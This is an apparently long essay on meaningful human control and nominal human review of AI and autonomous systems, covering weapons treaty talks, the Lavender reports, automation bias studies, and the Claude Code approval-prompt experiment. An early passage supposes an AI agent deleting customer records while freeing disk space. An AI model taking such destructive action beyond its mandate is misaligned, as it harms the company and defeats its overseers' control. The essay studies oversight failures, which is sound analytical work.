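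The account leaves open which reasons are the relevant moral ones, and somebody has to decide, since commanders can have terrible reasons. It may also be too easy to satisfy the tracing condition by pointing to one well-informed engineer who is far from the battlefield and has no say over how soldiers use the weapon. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues addressed this problem in *Meaningful Human Control* (2022) by proposing that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

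Both conditions also apply outside weapons. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to free up disk space and it deletes old customer records. The agent responded to the instruction but not to the company's obvious wish to keep its records, so it failed the tracking condition. If the manager who set it up did not know it could delete files, it probably failed the tracing condition too. Asking the manager to approve every command might not have helped, because the command that deleted the records could have looked like the others.

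### The American case for judgement

The United States rejects meaningful human control as a legal standard. Its policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. As the Lieber Institute article explains, US officials argue that no single threshold could suit every weapon, mission and environment. A system that shoots down drones over a base under attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a crowded city. A fixed rule could force operators to steer by hand when events move too fast for them, and would give an advantage to an enemy who ignored it. The US also argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters most, in telling civilians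 from combatants, weighing harm to civilians and taking precautions.

On this view, everyone involved remains accountable, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This includes the commanders who set the limits of the mission, the operators who step in when necessary, and the lawyers who review the weapon before it reaches the field.

The US has a good philosophical reason for preferring "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it observed that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively approving whatever strikes the weapon recommended. This is very close to Article 36's second premise. The directive also requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask for further instructions. In practice, the two sides agree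 on quite a lot.

States disagree about what a commander must be able to do. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan's delegation pointed out in the September talks that someone can act in good faith and with care while using a weapon they cannot restrain. It argued that care is a standard of conduct, whereas control requires an ability to act.

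A flexible standard can still be demanding, as Rule 11's requirement of reasonable inquiry is for US lawyers. Courts publish their reasons, so lawyers learn what counts as reasonable. But armed forces seldom publish how much judgement went into a particular strike, which makes it much harder for outsiders to tell whether the level was appropriate. Mako and Al-Thani suggest adding minimum review procedures, more explainable systems, and stricter control over the riskiest functions.

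The argument also involves the companies that supply the technology. In a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute article. The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy on human control. A supplier that accepts such terms relies on the military's view of how much human judgement is enough.

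### When there are only seconds

Air defence is the hardest case for requiring a person to approve each shot. If a ship's radar picks up an incoming missile 27 kilometres away, flying at 900 metres a second, the crew has 30 seconds before it hits. If ten arrive together, the crew has three seconds for each, less time than the debt-collection lawyer in New Jersey spent on one complaint.

At the Geneva talks in September 2026, Singapore objected to Ireland's proposal that people should keep the capacity to put their judgement into effect throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore said that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an engagement lasting seconds, and that constant control would contradict the idea of autonomy, according to a transcript of the talks (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

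Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control. It meant that whenever the law required someone to make a judgement, they had to be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. A ship's captain may be unable to judge each incoming missile but can decide when to turn the automatic mode on, which part of the sky it covers and when to turn it off because an airliner is due. Singapore is right about the final seconds, but they are only a small part of the time in which people can exercise control.

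An accident in the 2003 Iraq war supports Norway's answer. A US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British military inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of just the threat from Iraq. More time might have helped the battery's crew, but narrower criteria would have helped too, and somebody could have set them weeks before the accident.

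### What governments agreed, and what they did not

A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so any one of the treaty's 128 member states can block a text.

By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on much of a draft. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to ensure it:

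- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning as it goes;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects, to reduce harm to civilians.

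The draft also calls on states to train operators and reduce automation bias, but it does not require anyone to approve each target. It prohibits using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, so compliance depends mostly on what they know beforehand.

In the final week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, a good deal of the argument was about word order. The chair suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase implied continuous human control. Pakistan objected that if only the judgement was "human", somebody could read the text as allowing a machine to control itself. The United Kingdom thought human mechanisms were only one part of the control a military needs.

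The dispute over wording reflected a more serious disagreement about whether people can stop exercising judgement once a weapon is launched. The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway feared that this would make a decision before launch sufficient in every case, although the law requires constant care to spare civilians. Israel had nearly the opposite worry, that the draft might require a human determination for each use when design and planning could serve the same purpose.

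Suppose a commander confirms that nobody is at a fuel depot an hour's flight away, then sends autonomous drones to destroy it. Twenty minutes later, a surveillance aircraft reports families sheltering there. The commander's judgement was sound, but on Norway's view the commander must also be able to act on the new information, for example by calling the drones back. That seems right where a recall is possible, since the commander now knows that the attack would kill civilians. If nobody can recall the drones, the time and area limits need to be tight enough that such a change is unlikely during the attack.

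The Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, took a position between requiring constant human control and requiring human judgement only until launch. It told the meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in the particular attack. In a working paper for the session (ICRC, 2026), it also supported the draft's requirements that a weapon's functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations disputed those terms, and the chair amended the paragraph.

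The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report included a requirement of control and human judgement and specified how people exercise them, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Just before the adoption, Türkiye had stated for the record that it did not regard the phrase as a new legal standard or as requiring constant direct control, a United Nations transcript shows.

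The report also redefines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, without intervention by its human operator. The December draft had described a "functionally integrated" combination. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari warns that the looser wording could cover sensors and data systems merely because they can feed information to a weapon.

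The chair also distinguished between people who pick out a specific group of targets when planning an attack, such as a particular enemy formation, and people who give the weapon a category and let it choose targets within that category. A weapon that chooses within a category still counts as autonomous, so describing a type of target, even in great detail, is not the same as selecting the targets. The U.S. Copyright Office drew a similar distinction between a prompt and the picture it produces.

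The text lost some protections during the negotiations. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair dropped a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, because some states would not accept "shall" and "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result incomplete but a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

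In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), proposed that states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and finish a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva in November and did not agree to this. Jurist reported that opposition from states including the US and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the technology.

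The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. There is wide agreement on the kinds of control that matter, but no treaty yet requires states to use them.

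### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known accounts of human review in AI-assisted targeting come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike and had added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. The officers said the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

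At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate was the same across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it were marked by mistake. The officers' figures do not show how many of them the military attacked. According to the report, the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups did not have women in those roles. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to an armed group.

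The officers also said the military had approved wide use of the system after checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90% of them correct. This resembles the sample test that the American Bar Association accepts for contract summaries. But the association's approach assumes the test shows the tool is accurate enough for the job. A sample with one mistake in ten is a reason to check every name more closely, especially when a mistake can kill someone and the people near them.

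The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to check independently that each target met the legal definition. Outsiders cannot inspect the records that would settle the dispute. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a military can require independent checks that its officers do not have time to make.

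If the officers are right, these were level 1 reviews and the approvals were nominal. But Lavender, as they describe it, was probably not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets and carried out the strikes. A 20-second approval could therefore be enough to keep a system outside a treaty limited to weapons that attack without human intervention, just as a token reviewer might once have kept a company outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

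Much less is reliably known about the 2026 war with Iran. The US military acknowledged using AI tools there and said that people made the final decisions about what to strike. The officers in the Lavender report also made the final decisions, so that statement alone is weak evidence of substantive review. To judge the review, outsiders would need to know how long the reviewers had, what they saw besides the system's recommendation and how many recommendations they rejected.

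### Control before the act

The debt-collection cases require lawyers to apply their judgement to each complaint, and Article 22 requires that a reviewer be able to change each decision. Under the rules that states discussed in Geneva, however, a commander may be in control of an attack without reviewing any target as the weapon selects it. It seems odd to require less individual attention before a killing than before a loan refusal. Part of the explanation is that a ship's crew under attack can't take a day to decide, as a bank can. Another part is that a commander can sometimes attack where there are no civilians, whereas every loan refusal affects someone with a right to fair treatment.

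The closest civilian equivalent is responsible charge in engineering, because both standards give most weight to choices made before the result exists. On the report's scale, people would direct the operation at level 4 by choosing the targets, area and duration, while individual shots would be at level 0. Mazur allows something similar for English solicitors.

Some of the limits would also work well in civilian uses. Suppose an AI system drafts and sends loan refusals, and 2% of them are wrong. If it has to pause after every 50 for a person to check the results, it will send one wrong refusal on average before anyone can notice. If it pauses after every 5,000, it will send 100. A cap on the number of decisions between checks therefore limits the damage even if nobody reads them as they go out, provided the person checking can recognise a wrong one.

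Many people think that control before the act is not enough when the target is a human being. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or are too unpredictable to control, and for strict limits on the rest. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement during the November conference, it again urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. A radar station remains a radar station for the 20 minutes of an attack, but a soldier may surrender or be wounded in that time, and attacking them then becomes illegal. A commander who set the limits beforehand cannot know which soldiers this will apply to.

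## The view that nominal review misleads

The Israeli officer who said he added only a stamp of approval to each target was describing a review that did little to prevent mistakes. Critics of nominal review argue that such a stamp can be worse than no review at all. People may check a decision less carefully when they hear that a person approved it, and the approver is a convenient person to blame if it turns out to be wrong.

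### Blame for the nearest person

The moral crumple zone mentioned earlier is named after the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in highly automated systems, the nearest operator can instead end up protecting the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor, and part of its core melted. They thought there was too much water because a valve had stuck open and their instrument readings were misleading. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers mostly reported the accident as human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but objects that "human error" usually means the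 operator's error and seldom the designer's or the manager's.

Formal rules can have the same effect. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed. The supplier of an AI drafting tool can do something similar by requiring users in its terms to verify everything, even if it knows most of them don't have time.

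In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had chosen a safety measure that relied on someone staying alert for hours while almost nothing happened, which people are known to do badly.

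The idea fits the hurried bank employee much better than the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, whose blame was in proportion to their control. Operators also sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

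### A reviewer without a job description

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace much of the problem to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that people cope well with unusual cases and machines with repetitive ones, so they add a person and expect to get the strengths of both. But the combination has its own weaknesses. US regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. A person may well handle strange debris on the road better than software, but less than a second is too little time to do so.

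Lawmakers also rarely say what role the person should play. Crootof and her co-authors list nine possible roles: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons, showing respect for the people affected, bearing responsibility, showing that somebody did something, slowing the process, preserving a human job, and helping users deal with the system.

What a reviewer needs depends on what the review is for. Suppose a housing officer signs AI-drafted eviction letters. To correct errors, she needs the power to change a letter. To explain the decision to a tenant, she needs to understand how the system reached it, but not the power to change it. To take the blame, she only has to be there. If her employer never says which of these jobs she has, nobody can tell whether she is failing at it.

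In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some ban decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, so the policies create a "false sense of security". In his view, they make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can point to the person with the final say instead of defending the system.

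In one of his examples, Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. The police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. That criticism was partly fair, because the match was supposed to be only a lead, but blaming the detectives also made it easier to keep using the software. Another example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. The court also required written warnings about the score's limits. Crootof and colleagues note that such warnings had little effect in a later experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača.

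Green's argument depends on the claim that reviewers usually fail. If they caught most errors, the sense of security would not be false.

Wilson and colleagues coined "humanwashing" by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies advertise their environmental virtues and keep quiet about the damage they do. They partly blame the phrase "human in the loop", because "in the loop" has two meanings. In robotics, the loop is a circuit in which sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back, and a person can be part of that circuit. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is only kept informed. A supplier can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person has control when they only receive information.

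*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) tries to make the terms more precise by distinguishing people who are in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop and in command. Wilson's group doubts that any of these positions tells us what the person does. They would ask what effect the person has and who has shown it, and would suspect humanwashing if no effect was evident. Those are sensible questions for a large supplier. A small firm might have an excellent reviewer and no study to prove it, but it could still give examples of errors the reviewer had caught.

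### The same label on very different reviews

False assurance occurs when others trust an approval more than the review behind it justifies. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how large this gap can be.

Suppose an AI system drafts 2,000 letters and 10% of them are wrong. A nominal reviewer approves 99.5% of the good letters and 97% of the wrong ones. A substantive reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong letters but also 5% of the good ones.

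| | Good letters approved | Wrong letters approved | Share of approved letters that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,800 | 200 | 10.0% |
| Nominal review | 1,791 | 194 | 9.8% |
| Substantive review | 1,710 | 40 | 2.3% |

Both reviewers can truthfully label their letters "human reviewed". A customer who assumes the review was substantive when it was nominal faces an error rate more than four times as high as expected.

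A second signature would barely help. If another nominal reviewer had the same habits and made mistakes independently, 9.6% of the letters that both approved would still be wrong. The draft EU AI Act required two people to confirm some biometric identifications, which is a safeguard only if at least one of them checks properly and they check separately. Baum and Laux observe that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether they form their judgement apart from the system or through it. Two reviewers who read the system's summary of a case are likely to miss the same things.

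### Who relaxes because of the label

Customers may stop checking letters for themselves if the letters are labelled "human reviewed". Suppose that 200 letters are wrong and that customers would catch half of them if there were no review, so that 100 do damage. If a nominal reviewer stops six and customers trust the label and don't check the rest, 194 do damage.

Regulators sometimes accept a human reviewer in place of their own checks. US law exempts some software that advises doctors from medical device approval if the developer intends health professionals to be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. Duke University's team worked with regulators to make sure that its sepsis warning system qualified. This does not mean Duke's doctors reviewed the warnings badly, but as Crootof and her co-authors point out, the exemption depends on what the developer intends, not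 on what doctors do. If doctors rarely look at the basis for a recommendation, patients lose the regulator's check and gain very little in return.

Nominal review can mislead courts in a similar way. Several people in the United States have successfully challenged purely algorithmic government decisions, such as automatic disqualification from food assistance, by arguing that the procedure was unfair. Crootof's article notes that including a human undermines such challenges. A judge who sees an official's name on the decision may assume that the official considered the case, and the person affected usually has no record to show otherwise.

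Nominal review may also mislead the organisation that relies on it. In the example, the nominal reviewer approves 1,985 of the 2,000 letters, or just over 99%. A manager who treats the approval rate as the system's accuracy will think fewer than 1% of the letters contain mistakes, when the true figure is 10%. That manager will see little reason to pay for testing and may well give the reviewer more letters. LexBlog's *AI Security a Human in the Loop Is Essential Its Not Enough* (2026) likewise describes scrutiny falling as trust grows, though it still defends human review in legal work.

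### What the critics want instead

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically. This would stop agencies from treating a reviewer as a safeguard merely because a policy mentions one. But the process would be slow, and a test on past cases may not predict how reviewers behave after a year of routine approvals.

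Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to specify what job the person has and then regulate the whole system around that job. They point to US railway rules, under which designers of automatic train controls must give operators adequate warning before they have to act and explain why the system acted as it did. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can compare those assumptions with experience. A bank could likewise record that it expects its reviewers to catch 80% of wrong refusals. If an audit then found that they caught 3%, the bank would have little basis for calling them a safeguard.

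A further proposal, made by the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider in *Humans Outside the Loop*, is to shift liability from the people in the loop to the people outside it, whose choices determine whether an AI product is safe. A developer who had to pay for errors would have a reason to fix them instead of relying on a tired reviewer. Developers do not control how many files a customer gives each reviewer, which is a good reason to hold the organisation that sets the workload liable as well.

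The critics' case also implies that nobody should be personally blamed for what they could not control, so the bank, rather than its employee, would be responsible for a wrong refusal. The exception is someone who gave up control voluntarily, like the highly paid consultant in the earlier example.

### The case for keeping a name on the file

Defenders of routine approval can concede most of this and still want a person's name on each decision. Someone refused a benefit by "the system" may not know whom to ask for a reason. Naming an official gives them someone to ask, and that official has to reply or be seen to refuse. Elish herself thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

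Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, suggest a way to keep this benefit without nominal review. The algorithm would decide, and human experts would review only appeals. The experts would then see far fewer cases and could spend substantial time on each. Like the UK's right to human intervention after an automated decision, this would help only the people who complain.

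Approvals also leave evidence. Bock could use the law firm's computer records against it, and homeowners' lawyers could question the robo-signers under oath. Without a signer, both practices would have been harder to expose. A computer can log a fully automated decision too, but lawyers can also question a signer about what the organisation told its staff to do.

A glance may also catch a rare but serious error even if it misses nearly all ordinary ones. Suppose one demand letter in 10,000 is for £80,000 instead of £80, and each such letter costs the sender £50,000 in compensation. Glancing at 10,000 letters for ten seconds each takes about 28 hours, or £560 at £20 an hour. If a glance catches half of these errors, it saves £25,000 on average. Level 1 review would then be well worth paying for, though "checked for absurd amounts" would describe it more accurately than "human reviewed".

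Michigan's experience offers evidence for both sides. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and, if they did not reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to figures that Crootof and her co-authors cite, 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those with a human reviewer. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but if review explains much of the gap, even poor review spared many innocent people. Still, a court or employer who trusted a reviewed accusation would have been wrong nearly half the time. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding, which is the kind of remedy Green distrusts.

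### What evidence would decide between them

The value of review depends on both how many errors reviewers catch and how much less carefully everyone else checks. In the example with 2,000 letters, customers catch half of the errors when there is no label, which leaves 100 undetected. Nominal review still lets 194 wrong letters through, so it does net harm if the label reduces the share that customers catch even slightly, to below about 48.5%. Substantive review lets only 40 through, so customers could stop checking altogether and still be better off. If the rare disasters are serious enough, nominal review could be worth having even when customers catch less than 48.5% of the errors.

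There is some indirect evidence that people respond to a human presence. Crootof and her co-authors report that Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data came from mattered much more. But legitimacy differs from reliance, since someone may think a decision more legitimate because an official signed it and still read it just as carefully.

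A direct test would give three groups the same AI-drafted letters, some of them containing errors. The first group would see no label, the second would see "human reviewed", and the third would learn how long the reviewer had spent and what share of planted errors they usually caught. If the second group found as many errors as the first, the critics would have overstated the danger. If the second group found far fewer but the third did not, the label would be the main problem, and organisations could keep their quick approvals as long as they described them honestly.

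Experiments of this kind cannot show whether organisations cut back on testing once they have a reviewer. To find out, researchers would need to compare agencies' testing budgets, files per reviewer and errors that reach the public before and after a reviewer is added. They should also count how many complaints lead to a changed decision, since a named official who can never reverse a decision offers people little more than a point of contact.

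## Whether reviewers catch the errors

The two imaginary reviewers of the 2,000 letters caught 3% and 80% of the errors, and the rates for real reviewers vary even more. In one recent experiment, people who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands. In another, doctors kept their own correct answer against wrong AI advice 92% of the time when the advice came without a source that seemed to support it. How many errors people catch depends heavily on how easily they can check the answer against something else and how many items they have already approved.

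### Doctors given faulty advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as their usual resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the faulty advice and 90.5% without it.

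NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in each group used it. The average difference between the groups understates the effect of the planted errors, because three of the six recommendations had none. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given flawed advice scored an average of about 28 points lower on the other three. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have with no advice.

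*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

AI help can still improve overall accuracy if the AI system is usually right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers unaided and 736 with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so wrong answers fell from 215 to about 128.

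The most reassuring result comes from a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. The pathologists did worse with it than without it in 32, and only 12, a tenth of the system's errors, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Wrong predictions therefore seldom misled a pathologist who would otherwise have been right.

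This is far better than the best-known earlier result. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category on a standard scale of cancer suspicion that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten categories were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, but still fewer than half (45.5%) when it was wrong.

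A follow-up study of 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that training protects against automation bias. The odds of this bias among the more senior trainees were about a tenth of those among the juniors (odds ratio 0.09). With so few trainees, the true difference could be much smaller. The trainees also worked from written descriptions instead of images.

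Dratsch's pretend system was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, and a hospital would probably stop using a system that bad. Real systems make fewer mistakes, but rare mistakes may be harder to notice. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

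Reviewers of a more accurate system may catch a smaller share of its errors but still let fewer through in total. If a system is wrong 30% of the time and reviewers miss 55% of the errors, about 16 wrong answers in every 100 get past them. If it is wrong 2% of the time and they miss 95% of the errors, about two get past. The second group of reviewers adds almost nothing, but a manager who looked only at the final error rate might think they were excellent.

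### A dangerous command among safe ones

Programmers who use Anthropic's Claude Code have traditionally had to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more approval prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

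Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with the checker, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers were also not working on their own code, and a programmer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully. The comparison doesn't count false alarms, so a checker that blocked every command would score 100%.

Still, the commands that the checker missed seem to have fooled people as well. The testers stopped only six of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

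People who check text have similar trouble when they have nothing independent to check it against. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether factual claims were true. Some read ChatGPT's explanation of why a claim was true or false, and others read passages from Wikipedia. Those who read ChatGPT's explanation were faster and about as accurate overall, but tended to believe the explanation when it was wrong. They were reviewing at level 2, and the Wikipedia readers were at level 3.

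Professional experience does not keep reviewers from missing AI errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, but the rate was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4. They could have checked GPT-4's answer against the interview notes that came with the problem, which contained the information they needed.

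### Recommendations that discriminate

A reviewer may also need to notice errors that show up only across many cases. For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system designed to be fair, and others got a generic one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

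The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias about nationality. The participants' preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI advice as without it. So they exercised some judgement of their own, but it did not correct the system's bias and sometimes added to it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

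The professionals were not necessarily careless. Suppose a bank's system refuses 30% of German applicants and 45% of equally qualified foreign ones. Each refusal may have a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, and a loan officer who sees ten files a day is unlikely to notice the difference. Someone comparing a thousand decisions could find it in an afternoon. This supports Baum and Laux's suggestion that a separate person review the overall pattern. It also suggests that even a level 3 check of each file would miss some of the errors that matter most.

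### What approval rates can show

Outside experiments, the usual evidence is how often people approve what the AI proposes. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run commands, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. Anthropic may be right, but as with the override rates discussed earlier, nobody can tell from the figure alone.

A formula shows why. Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of good outputs that they reject by mistake. Then

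override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

An override rate depends on how often the computer is wrong, how often reviewers catch its errors, and how often they change correct results. At the Polish job centres described earlier, staff changed 0.58% of the computer's classifications. Even if they never changed a correct one, the computer could have been wrong in 1% of cases, with staff catching 58% of its errors, or wrong in 20%, with staff catching 3%.

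*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that 49.3% of the Polish counsellors had changed at least one classification. Counsellors feared punishment for overrides, had to justify each change in writing, and had little time to think. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after, and in 2015 most of the interviews took no more than four minutes.

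But the counsellors also influenced the result in ways the override rate does not measure. They chose which of the fixed answers best matched what the person had said. Homelessness was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or "lack of job search skills" depending on the person's circumstances. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest category whatever the formula produced. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes a similar range. Many clerks left the decision to the computer, while others treated its result as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

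It is not even clear what a correct classification would have been, because the labour ministry had tuned the formula to divide people among the three categories in roughly fixed proportions, without estimating anyone's chances of finding a job. If a counsellor disagreed with the result, nothing that happened later could show whether the counsellor was right.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

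Hasty approval is much older than AI. Police in the United States usually need a judge to confirm that they have probable cause, meaning good enough grounds, before they search a home or a phone. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 reviews of electronic warrant applications in Utah between 2017 and 2020. The system recorded when a judge opened and decided each application. Half of the reviews took three minutes and three seconds or less, and about one approval in ten took less than a minute. Judges approved more than 93% of applications the first time and about 98% eventually.

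No AI system had recommended anything to these judges. They had the training, the authority and, at least in principle, the time to say no. Three minutes is much longer than the four seconds spent on Bock's complaint, but in that time a judge has to read the police officer's sworn statement, judge the evidence and prepare the warrant. Someone who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute, would get through about 760 words.

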